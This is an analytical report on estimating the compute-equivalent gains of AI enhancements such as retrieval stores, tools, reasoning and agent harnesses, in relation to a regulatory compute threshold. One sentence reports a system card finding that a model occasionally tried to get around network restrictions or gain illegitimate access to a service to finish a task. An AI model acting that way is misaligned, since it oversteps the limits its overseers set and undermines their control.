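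*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions written to catch models repeating popular misconceptions. More than half come from a set from which the team had removed questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a 350-million-parameter model gave the true but useless answer "You smash a mirror", while the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck. In general the largest models were the least truthful, probably because they had learned human misconceptions more thoroughly. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models perform worse, lists TruthfulQA as an example from earlier research.

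A stricter score counts only answers that are both true and informative, so a model gets no credit for saying "no comment". Nakano and colleagues found that GPT-3's result on this score didn't rise with size either, so there is no C′, at least within the range of models they tested. The 220 is the size of the largest bare model divided by the size of the smallest. If OpenAI had tested a bare model ten times larger and it had done equally badly, the same procedure would have given a gain above 2,200.

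The best WebGPT model gave true and informative answers to 54% of the questions, while Lin and colleagues measured 21% for the best bare GPT-3. This improvement is real, but it can't be expressed as training compute.

The measure fails more completely when no bare model can do the task. A model trained before last summer can't have that summer's temperatures for Seville in its weights, however much compute was used to train it, so the research assistant's search engine has no compute equivalent for that question. Davidson and colleagues recognise the problem and give no figure for many scaffolds, including a chemistry agent that searches the web, writes code and sends instructions to a laboratory robot. A bare model only outputs text, so more training wouldn't allow it to handle liquids. An average of the published gains therefore leaves out some of the cases that would worry a regulator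 most.

### A gain of 1.2 million

Minerva, a Google model for mathematics and science, shows the risk of extending a fitted line too far. Its developers fine-tuned an existing model, PaLM, on scientific papers, preserving the mathematical notation. They also used majority voting, in which the model attempts each problem many times and submits the most common answer.

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. All PaLM models were trained on the same 780 billion tokens, so this direct comparison implies that fine-tuning was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 67. When Davidson and colleagues instead fitted a log-linear curve to PaLM's scores, they estimated a multiple of 1,700 for fine-tuning alone and 1,200,000 for fine-tuning with majority voting.

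PaLM-8B took about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Multiplying that by 1.2 million gives 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 4,500 times the European threshold. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the log-linear curve doesn't describe how performance grows. If bare models improve slowly on a hard test at first and faster later, a line fitted to the slow part has a small b, which makes the calculated gain very large. The fitted line also has no upper limit, although a benchmark score can't go above 100%.

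On easier tests, the fitted gain from the same two enhancements was much smaller, at 6 on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and 12 on a collection of multiple-choice science questions. They presumably aren't 200,000 times more useful for competition problems than for school problems, so most of the difference probably comes from the fitted curve.

Davidson and colleagues give a similar estimate for the LATS agent in their text but leave it out of their summary table. They estimate that its gain on HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, is equivalent to about 400 times more training compute. The best version of LATS scored 71, which is 39 points above the 32 scored by a simpler agent called ReAct. In another study, GPT-4 scored 15 points above GPT-3.5 with an estimated ten times the training compute. At that rate, a 39-point gain would take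 10^(39/15) ≈ 400 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues describe the result as very uncertain, and they fit the curve relating score to compute to only two data points, although their own procedure asks for at least three.

The test conditions weaken it further. Zhou and colleagues used only 100 questions and, following earlier studies, told the agent after each attempt whether its answer was correct. The version that scored 71 tried to answer from memory first and searched after failing. Users of a research assistant can't give it that feedback, because they wouldn't need to ask if they knew the correct answer. The version that used search throughout scored 63, and putting that score into the formula reduces the gain from 400 to about 120.

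Sampling ReAct up to 50 times only raised its score from 32 to 38, so feedback doesn't explain all of the gain. LATS evidently made better use of its attempts. The HumanEval result is more convincing, because the agent relied on tests that a model had written and never saw the real ones until it submitted a solution.

### Poorly trained baselines and chosen benchmarks

The definition assumes compute-optimal training, in which the developer divides compute between model size and data in the way that gives the best performance. Many of the models behind the 2023 estimates weren't trained this way. PaLM-540B was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, compared with almost 100 for PaLM-8B. A better-balanced model could have matched PaLM-540B with less compute, so comparisons with PaLM-540B overstate the value of enhancements.

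Davidson and colleagues checked how much undertrained baselines matter for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. With PaLM as the baseline, the gain was equivalent to about 9 times the training compute on several benchmarks and more than 67 times on one. When they repeated the calculation with newer models that were probably better balanced, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 times on seven benchmarks. On an eighth, the gain could not be calculated because, without the prompting, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one. The newer set of benchmarks also contained fewer mathematical and symbolic tasks, so undertrained baselines probably explain only part of the fall.

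The calculated gain can also be too low if C is higher than the compute needed to reach the model's bare score. This can happen when developers train a small model on far more data than is compute-optimal, which they often do because a small model is cheaper to run. The 70-billion-parameter model in the running example was trained on 214 tokens per parameter.

Benchmark choice mostly pushes the numbers up. Researchers tend to test a new method where it does well, and they are more likely to include a comparison with larger models if their method wins. Davidson and colleagues added to this bias in their 2023 procedure by usually keeping the highest gain from all the possible pairs of models on a benchmark. But many of their figures are lower bounds, and the true gains can be much higher. I trust their broad conclusion, that cheap enhancements can match one or two orders of magnitude of extra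 training on suitable tasks, more than any single number in the table. Their short summary of the paper gives a typical range of 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks.

### Why the gains do not carry over or multiply

A gain measured on a small model may not hold for a large one. Toolformer also tested its method on models with as few as 124 million parameters, and the smallest mostly couldn't make good use of the tools until they reached around 775 million. Most tool estimates in the survey come from models trained with roughly 10^20 to 10^23 FLOP, whereas the 70-billion-parameter example took about 420 times as much compute as GPT-J. A larger model may gain more from a search engine because it uses it more skilfully, or less because it already knows most of what the search would find.

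Variation with scale also makes the definition ambiguous. The gain can be measured by how many times more training compute a model without tools would need to match one with tools, or by how many times less a developer could use by giving tools to a smaller model. These two factors are equal only if the gain is the same at every scale. The second is more useful for a threshold because it indicates how far below 10^25 FLOP a developer could stay while matching a model trained with that amount but given no tools.

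Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from combining enhancements, though they had too little data to measure the effect. If they are right, combining Toolformer (a gain of 20), chain-of-thought prompting (9) and checking 100 candidate solutions (26, according to the survey) would yield less than the product of the three gains, 4,680.

In a small example from the LATS experiments, letting the simpler ReAct agent reflect on its mistakes raised its HotpotQA score by 19 points, from 32 to 51. Within LATS, reflection raised the score by only 5 points, from 58 to 63. Zhou and colleagues suggest that search and reflection help with many of the same questions, which would leave fewer for reflection to fix when search is already in use.

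AlphaCode is a programming model from 2022. Its developers added six enhancements, one after another, to a version with a billion parameters. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six additions lowered the score slightly. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the six together improved performance about as much as training with 6 times the compute would have.

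### Reasoning models

The research organisation Epoch AI later applied the measure to reasoning models, which get additional reinforcement learning and write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. It published its estimate almost a year after the release of OpenAI's o1, the first prominent reasoning model.

The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the compute and benchmark scores of earlier GPT models. This curve flattens near the maximum score, which avoids one of the faults in the Minerva estimate. They used it to estimate how much pre-training compute would match o1's score, then divided that figure by the compute of GPT-4o, which they took to be o1's base model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the gain was a factor of about 9. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged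 from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

Epoch AI acknowledges weaknesses in its estimate. Neither company had confirmed which model was built on which, and there were few data points. The fitted curve also mixes the effect of compute with that of better training methods, which probably makes the estimate too low. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks in its collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, but benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning models do best on such tasks. The post adds that a very large gain may correspond to a training run that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text.

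For Anthropic's models, Epoch AI could separate the effect of extra training from that of longer reasoning during use, and each contributed roughly half of the gain. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each part multiplies the effective compute by about 3. A count of cumulative training compute would include the reinforcement learning, which probably added less than 20%, but not the longer reasoning, which made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as much text.

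This estimate is for reasoning and can't be used for tools, because the o1 comparison doesn't show what a search engine would add to a model that already reasons well. Neither Epoch AI nor Davidson and colleagues trained any models for the purpose, so both relied on pairs that others had published. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues recommended a better design, in which researchers train one family of models compute-optimally at several sizes, choose the benchmarks in advance, and test every model with and without the enhancement. Researchers have since run controlled experiments of this kind on retrieval, where they can vary the size of both the datastore and the model.

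## How much training compute is a searchable document store worth?

For language models trained with up to 7 × 10^23 FLOP, adding a document store has helped on exam questions about as much as three to seven times more training compute would have. A store helps far more on questions about obscure facts and only a little on very hard science questions. These results come from controlled experiments, so they rely on less guesswork than the 2023 estimates.

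### From a question to a passage

Unlike RETRO, most retrieval systems now need no extra layers and work with any model. The developer cuts the documents into chunks of a few hundred words. An embedding model, usually much smaller than the main model, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It is trained to give similar vectors to texts on the same subject. An index stores all the vectors.

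When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector q as well, and the search software compares it with each chunk's vector d:

similarity = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

The chunks with the highest similarity are the question's nearest neighbours. Comparing the question with every chunk is slow in a large store, so the software can sort the vectors into clusters beforehand and search only those closest to the question. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, searched 64 of up to 65,536 clusters. Searching so few saves a lot of time but can miss a good passage.

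A passage on the right subject may still lack the answer. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a model that processes the question and one passage together and scores how well they match. Scoring every passage in the store would take too long, so the reranker scores only the best hundred or so candidates. The scaffold then places the few highest-scoring passages in the language model's input.

Suppose a user of the chemistry assistant from the earlier example asks what yield a 1987 paper reported for a reaction. The search returns a hundred passages about that reaction, the reranker moves the paper's results section to the top, and the model copies the yield into its answer. The model can do this without having memorized the paper, as long as it can read chemistry papers.

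### Why rare facts take so many parameters

A model learns a fact mainly through repeated exposure to it in the training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. The team also retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many such documents, so the documents were probably the cause of the higher accuracy.

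Larger models recall more rare facts, but each further gain requires multiplying the model's size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated the trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and found that BLOOM would need over 10^18 parameters to match people who had the background text in front of them. Elsewhere they give 10^15 for competitive accuracy on rare facts. Because the two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, they are better read as signs that the required size is impractically large than as forecasts. When the team gave much smaller models the right Wikipedia paragraph, the difficulty with rare facts disappeared.

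More recent models show the same pattern. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether they were real. Model size and the number of publications on the topic explained 60% of the variation among 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The fitted slopes imply that having a tenth as many publications on a topic lowers the quality score about as much as cutting the model's size by a factor of 2.3 (calculated here using the slope for Meta's Llama models).

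The weights can also hold only a limited amount of information. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in small models trained on random sequences. An earlier study that used invented biographies found about 2 bits. At those rates, a 70-billion-parameter model could store 18 to 32 gigabytes, while its 15 trillion training tokens would take up roughly 60,000 gigabytes as plain text. Much of that text is repetitive, so the comparison exaggerates the loss, but most of the detail clearly can't fit. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that Morris and colleagues used too little training compute to fill their larger models. If so, the true capacity is higher.

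Better training methods don't seem to reduce the number of parameters a model needs to store rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open models of many sizes on about 1,300 factual questions of varying obscurity. Newer models did no better than older ones with the same number of parameters, although small models have become much better at reasoning. The paper is a preprint by one researcher at a company and needs replication. If the finding is right, a datastore's advantage on obscure facts should last. Li also found that factual knowledge in mixture-of-experts models follows the total number of parameters more closely than the number of active parameters, which the training-compute formula uses.

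### The first open trillion-token store

*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an open store of 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers, code and encyclopedias. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 correctly answered 64.1% of TriviaQA questions without the store and 77.0% with it. On Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into a search engine, its score rose from 26.6% to 34.6%. With fewer than 100 billion tokens in the store, it beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 without a store on both tests.

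The smaller model did not overtake the larger one on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to physics. Its score rose only from 45.8% to 49.3%.

The team also compared models at equal training compute, counting the compute used to embed the store. Models with retrieval did better on factual questions. Embedding a text with the team's 177-million-parameter embedding model takes about 1/120 of the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text (calculated from the parameter counts). The team used checkpoints saved partway through longer training runs, and these tend to be weaker than models whose training was planned to end at that point.

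The Pythia models, trained on up to 300 billion tokens, used the store well on TriviaQA but were too weak to benefit on MMLU, where even the 12-billion-parameter model scored close to chance. The OLMo models, trained on more and better data, improved on both. Models evidently learn to copy a name out of a passage early in training but need more training before they can use a passage to work out an answer.

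### Five models and their own training data

In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to the one Davidson and colleagues had recommended two years earlier. They trained five models of the same design, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly compute-optimal. They then tested each model with and without retrieval from the collection that had supplied its training data. The collection held about 1.2 trillion tokens of web text, scientific papers, Wikipedia and mathematics.

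To convert the gains into compute, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the five MMLU scores without retrieval, where C is training compute and y the share of correct answers:

y = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + e^(−0.7968 × (log₁₀ C − 22.394)))

The 0.25 is the score from guessing among four options. The curve levels off at 0.9407, the estimated maximum score given the errors in the benchmark.

The smallest model, trained with 5.64 × 10^21 FLOP, scored 0.6063 with retrieval. The curve gives the compute a model would need to score that without retrieval:

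1. Subtract 0.25 and divide by 0.6907, which gives 0.516.
2. Take the log-odds, ln(0.516 / 0.484), which is about 0.063.
3. Divide by 0.7968 to get 0.08, and add 22.394 to get 22.474.
4. Raise 10 to that power, which gives 2.98 × 10^22 FLOP.

Dividing by 5.64 × 10^21 gives a gain of 5.28. The average over the five models is 4.86.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | MMLU alone | MMLU with retrieval | Published gain | Gain with both scores read off the curve (arithmetic) |
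|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.64 × 10^21 | 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.28 | 7.8 |
| 1.90 × 10^22 | 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.17 | 4.9 |
| 7.04 × 10^22 | 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.74 | 4.3 |
| 1.74 × 10^23 | 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.23 | 4.0 |
| 7.34 × 10^23 | 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.88 | 4.0 |

The published gains fall from 7.17 to 2.88 as the models grow, and Fang and colleagues conclude that retrieval becomes less effective with scale. But their method takes the retrieval score from the curve and the base model's compute from the actual training run. If a base model did slightly better or worse than the curve predicts, the gain includes that difference.

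The last column removes that mismatch by using the curve to convert both scores to compute. The smallest model's score of 48.7% corresponds to 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about a third less than the model used, so its gain rises to 7.8. The largest model scored 1.4 points below the curve, which accounts for all of the difference between 4.0 and 2.9. Measured this way, the gain drops early and then stays at about 4. The early rise from 5.28 to 7.17 also disappears. The paper presents that rise as a sign that better base models use retrieval better.

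Neither column is clearly right. The last column assumes that whatever pushed a model off the curve affected its score with retrieval equally, and five models are too few to test this assumption. The fall to 2.88 is weak evidence that retrieval stops helping at larger scales, particularly because the curve had to be extrapolated to 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP for that row, almost three times the compute of the largest model. In a direct comparison that doesn't rely on the curve, the second-largest model with retrieval beat the largest without it, 77.8% to 76.3%, even though the largest used 4.2 times as much training compute.

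These figures exclude the compute used for embedding. Passing 1.2 trillion tokens through the 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model takes about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. That is a quarter of the smallest model's training compute, and counting it would reduce the published 5.28 to about 4.2. It is only 0.2% of the largest model's training compute.

### Was the answer already in the store?

The smallest model trained on 147 billion tokens, at most an eighth of the store, so part of its gain could have come from text it hadn't seen. Fang and colleagues tested this by limiting retrieval to only the text it had trained on, which lowered its MMLU score from 60.6% to 58.6%. By the published method, that is still a gain of about 3.8 (arithmetic). The model had already processed all of this text once, but it answered better when it could look up the relevant part.

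The store also contained test questions. The team found 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in these widely used training datasets. When they removed every document that shared a run of 16 tokens with an MMLU question or 26 tokens with a MATH-500 problem, MMLU scores hardly changed. The benefit on MATH-500 shrank but remained substantial. Some contamination may remain, because the filter would miss paraphrased questions.

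Retrieval helped more in science and technology than in the humanities, which would be surprising if retrieval only supplied facts. The average gain was 6.2 for science and technology, 3.5 for the social sciences, 2.5 for the humanities and 9.3 for a mixed group that includes medicine and business. Fang and colleagues suggest that scientific material may be harder to absorb in training and that a longer input may give the model more room to process a question.

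The source of the text mattered more in some subjects than in others. For the smallest model, the full store added 16.9 points in high-school physics, while a random sample as large as the model's training data added only 5.7. In virology, the full store added 16.9 points and the sample added 15.2.

### A small model with a large library

The same team gave this store to Llama 3.1 8B, a finished model from Meta that they had not trained.

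| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B alone | With retrieval and reranking | With majority voting and varied passages as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.5% | 74.0% | Not tested |
| MMLU | 71.6% | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| MATH-500 | 48.7% | 56.8% | 64.4% |
| GPQA (very difficult science questions) | 30.6% | 34.8% | 36.8% |

SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, and Wikipedia contains over 70% of the answers, so finding the right page is most of the task. Improving the document store raised the same model's score by about 30 points. The model got 55.4% with a ready-made copy of Wikipedia from 2023, and 69.0% with a newer copy that the team had extracted more carefully, keeping tables and information boxes. It got 85.2% when the team also added the pages outside Wikipedia that are listed as sources in the benchmark.

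On GPQA, retrieval and reranking added 7.7 points in physics, 2.2 in chemistry and 0.5 in biology. Without retrieval, the model scored 26.4% in chemistry, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it may have been too weak to use good passages. A stronger model might gain more from the same store, or might need it less.

Fang and colleagues convert the MMLU improvement into a gain of 3.56 for retrieval and reranking, 2.10 for majority voting alone and 8.14 for the two together. The product of the separate gains is 7.5, so they roughly multiplied here, contrary to what Davidson and colleagues expected of combined enhancements. Adding varied passages raised the gain to 11.1. These figures all use the curve from the five other models, although Llama was trained on far more tokens per parameter than they were.

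### Dividing text between the weights and the store

Singh and colleagues asked how a developer with a fixed amount of text should divide it between training and retrieval. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text and gave them stores of up to 20 billion. They measured the perplexity of the correct answer and fitted this formula, in which a lower L is better:

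L = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) − C·N^(−δ)·(D/N)^(−ζ)·log(1 + ηR) + L₀

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the store. The first two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, and L₀ is the error that remains however large they get. The term with the minus sign is the benefit of retrieval. If δ is positive, larger models benefit less, and if ζ is positive, models with more training tokens per parameter benefit less.

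On Natural Questions the fitted δ is 0.60, so a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, would get about a quarter of the benefit from retrieval. On a test of common sense δ is −0.43, so larger models benefit more. The formula predicted scores it hadn't been fitted to with an average error of 6.3%, compared with 9.2% for a version without retrieval.

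In the median case, a fairly small store, with one token per parameter, gave 91% of the largest improvement the team observed. Shao and colleagues saw no sign of saturation at over a trillion tokens, which seems to conflict with this result. But both teams plotted results against the logarithm of the store's size, and on that scale a steady rise means that each further gain takes several times more text. The text in the two stores also differed. A complete copy of Wikipedia often contains the one page that answers a SimpleQA question, but another billion tokens of random web pages probably won't.

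A store of text the model had already trained on gave 72–92% of the benefit of a store of new text, for models with at least 728 million parameters. The advantage of new text was greatest for lightly trained models. Together with the 58.6% that Fang and colleagues measured, this is good evidence that retrieval works largely by giving a model access to information it trained on but did not retain.

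Which models benefit most from retrieval depends on what the researchers measure. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most in small, lightly trained models, but it raised accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks most in larger, better-trained ones. A model can give the correct answer a higher probability and still choose a wrong one. For example, if a passage raises a small model's probability for the right option from 10% to 20% and for a wrong option from 30% to 40%, the model still answers incorrectly.

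Accuracy gains grew with model size in the Pythia experiment, but Fang and colleagues found that the improvement on MMLU shrank steadily, from 11.9 points in their smallest model to 5.5 in their largest. The two experiments cover different sizes, since the largest Pythia model tested has 3 billion parameters and Fang and colleagues' smallest model has 6.4 billion. A plausible explanation is that accuracy gains grow until a model can make good use of a passage, then shrink as it can answer more questions without retrieval. Nobody has tested the whole range in one experiment.

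### Larger models and other tasks

The largest model that Singh and colleagues trained used 1.35 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a seven-thousandth of the European threshold of 10^25. The largest model from Fang and colleagues used about a fourteenth of the threshold, and the 70-billion-parameter model in the running example used almost nine times as much compute as Fang's. No controlled comparison with larger models seems to have appeared since.

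MMLU would be a poor benchmark for this comparison. Near the middle of the fitted curve, one percentage point corresponds to about 18% more training compute. At 10^25 FLOP the curve is flatter and one point works out to about 50% more, so a small change in how testers phrase the questions could considerably change the estimated compute gain. A test of rare facts would leave more room for improvement, but it would measure little besides recall.

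Fang and colleagues also gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from public code collections, and the share of programming problems it solved rose from 37.9% to 42.8%. This suggests retrieval still helps a much stronger model, but it is a single comparison, and the gain can't be converted into training compute without a family of models to compare it with.

Both studies also measured answers to questions, nearly all of which had one short correct response. Regulators worry about tasks such as planning an attack or finding out why a laboratory procedure failed, which require a person or a model to combine many sources and notice mistakes. The 6.4-billion-parameter model gained its 17 extra points in virology on exam questions, so the gain is weak evidence of whether a document store would help somebody grow a virus.

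The experiments also used retrieval in a very limited way. Software searched with the text of the question and gave the model a few passages, and the model could not ask for more. When Singh and colleagues added the correct answer to the search query, which no user could do, the passages became more useful on factual questions, so part of the limit came from the search. A model that can write its own queries, read the results and search again may find passages that a single search misses.

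## How much do code execution, web search and agent software add?

Web search and code execution together have added 5 to 17 percentage points to recent models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. Changing only the agent software has sometimes added far more. On a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one version of this software and 98.6% with another. Most of these gains can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of training compute, partly because no amount of training could supply some of what tools provide.

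### What tools provide

A language model multiplying long numbers predicts the digits token by token and can get any of them wrong, whereas a code interpreter returns the exact product. Web search supplies information that is newer than the training data, such as last summer's temperatures in Seville, or otherwise missing from it.

A model also keeps no memory between requests, so it can use earlier work only if software puts a record of it into the input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns this job to the harness, which manages the current input, a scratchpad for work in progress and a long-term database.

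Finally, tools let a model act, for instance by sending an email or starting an experiment, so its mistakes have effects outside the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model occasionally tried to get around network restrictions or gain illegitimate access to a service, apparently to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

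### Checking sums without a calculator

Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, analysed how much a model has to memorise in order to check additions. The model sees an equation a + b = c and must judge whether it is true. If a and b can each be any whole number from 0 to M − 1, then c can be anything from 0 to 2M − 2, and the number of possible equations is:

M × M × (2M − 1) ≈ 2M³

For numbers below 1,000, that makes about 2 billion equations. For numbers below 10,000, it makes about 2 trillion.

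Kang and colleagues then apply an earlier theorem, by which a model with close to the lowest possible error must store information at least in proportion to the size of its training set. They assume the training set is about as large as the set of possible equations, so the memorised information grows at least as fast as M³. If each equation took one bit, a model that stores 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity Morris and colleagues measured, would need over half a billion parameters for numbers below 1,000 and over 500 billion for numbers below 10,000.

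A model with a calculator doesn't need to store anything about the training examples in its weights, because the calculator checks every equation correctly.

The result depends on the strong assumption that the model always calls the calculator correctly, and it leaves out what the model must learn to do so. More importantly, the cubic figure makes sense only for a model that treats each sum as a separate fact. A short program can add numbers of any size without storing a table of sums, and a model that had learned to carry digits wouldn't need one either.

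Real models seem to fall in between. Kang and colleagues asked two Llama models to check several three-digit calculations at once. The 1-billion-parameter model got much worse as the number of calculations rose, while the 3-billion-parameter model stayed reliable, presumably because it had learned a better procedure. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of its decline. The theorem is therefore best read as an explanation of why a calculator helps a small model, and its cubic growth rate shouldn't be used to estimate how large a model must be without one.

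### Solutions that do not fit in the budget

Lin and Xu (2025) give two more general proofs in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*. The first compares two copies of the same model on a problem whose solution includes the output of a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string of m bits. One copy can compute the string by running code, while the other can only guess it, with a 2^(−m) chance of being right. For a 256-bit string, that is about 1 in 10^77. Under any sensible cut-off for what counts as a reachable solution, only the copy that runs code can reach this one.

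This proof treats the hash function as a black box. A real hash function is a published series of steps, which a text-only model could in principle work through in writing. The second proof deals with that possibility by limiting the number of tokens.

1. Set a budget of B tokens for the prompt, the model's output and everything that passes to and from the tool.
2. Choose a task whose written working grows with its size n, such as checking every number from 1 to n.
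3. Make n large enough for the written working to exceed B.
4. Let the other copy write a loop, which takes a few dozen tokens however large n is.

At ten tokens per number, checking 10 million numbers in writing would take 100 million tokens, about a hundred times the capacity of a million-token context. A longer context raises the size at which the text-only model fails, but some tasks will always be too large for it, regardless of how much compute was used in training.

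Several conditions limit what the theorem proves. The task must have no shortcut, which rules out adding the numbers from 1 to 10 million, since algebra does that in one line. The model must be able to write a correct program, and the budget doesn't count the program's running time. A loop that tries every 256-bit key is only a few lines long, but it would never finish. The data must also be small or stored outside the prompt. Lin and Xu give a system of 1,000 linear equations as an example of a task that code solves in a few tokens, but its million coefficients would exceed most budgets if they had to appear in the prompt. The theorem shows that some tasks can be done only by the model with tools, but not how common those tasks are in practice.

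Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to other tools. A text-only model can't guess the contents of a web page it has never seen, any more than it can guess a hash. It can't keep track of more information than fits in its context, and it can't know how a real environment will respond to an action until it takes that action.

### Eight attempts with Python, 256 without

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems and let it run Python during training. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, this model solved 68.4% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 51.8% for a text-only model. On 512 of the hardest problems in the Omni-MATH collection, the scores were 51.3% and 35.9%.

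The text-only scores appear to come from Qwen3-8B without this extra training, so some of the first-attempt gain may come from the training and not from Python. Results over many attempts are more informative. With 256 attempts at each Omni-MATH problem, the model with Python solved 82.0% of the problems at least once, and the text-only model solved 68.4%. The model with Python had already reached 68.7% with eight attempts. By contrast, earlier research suggested that reinforcement learning on text alone mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

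Python helped even on problems that needed little computation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how well each problem suited a standard algorithm, and on the least suitable problems the model with Python was still about 9 points ahead of the same model without it after 256 attempts. In one example, the model used code to check whether an idea was worth pursuing. It found the roots of several polynomials, which supported a guess that it then tried to prove algebraically.

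### Humanity's Last Exam

Developers often report scores on Humanity's Last Exam both with and without tools. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with tools in which the model had web search, a program to fetch pages, code execution and up to 3 million tokens per question, with software shortening the context every 50,000 tokens. Anthropic blocked the websites it knew discussed the exam's questions. Another model then checked the transcripts for answers copied from such pages, and those answers counted as wrong.

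The other pairs of scores come from less direct sources. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *System Card*, a post by be7a on the forum Hacker News, and those for Claude Mythos 5 come from a forum comment on that model's *System Card*. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* quotes DeepSeek's own figures for its open-weight model V4 Pro, but DeepSeek didn't describe the tools the model used.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of errors removed (arithmetic) |
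|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16 points below Mythos 5 when neither had tools, but with tools it scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 without them. People would actually use Mythos 5 with tools too, and when both models had them, Mythos 5 still led by 4.5 points.

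These figures don't show how much each tool contributed, because the Mythos Preview test added search, code execution and a much larger token allowance at once, and nobody seems to have published separate scores for each. The differences between companies are also uncertain, since a more thorough search engine or a shorter list of blocked websites could raise a score. Even repeating the test exactly would leave some noise. With 2,500 questions and a score near 64%, the standard error is about 1 point, so the two Mythos models are effectively tied when they have tools.

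### One model in two harnesses

Comparisons of scaffolds are often cleaner because testers can keep everything else the same. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model in two scaffolds. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's benchmark of small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trial and error.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. ARC Prize's other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

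Those two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, maximum for the first and high for the second. The full results allow a comparison at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
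| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

Astra had no web search or code interpreter in either harness. The gap therefore measures the effect of the harness, particularly how it manages the model's context, and not the value of search or code. With reasoning turned off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the 61.5-point gap in the last row probably comes mostly from keeping a better record of the game.

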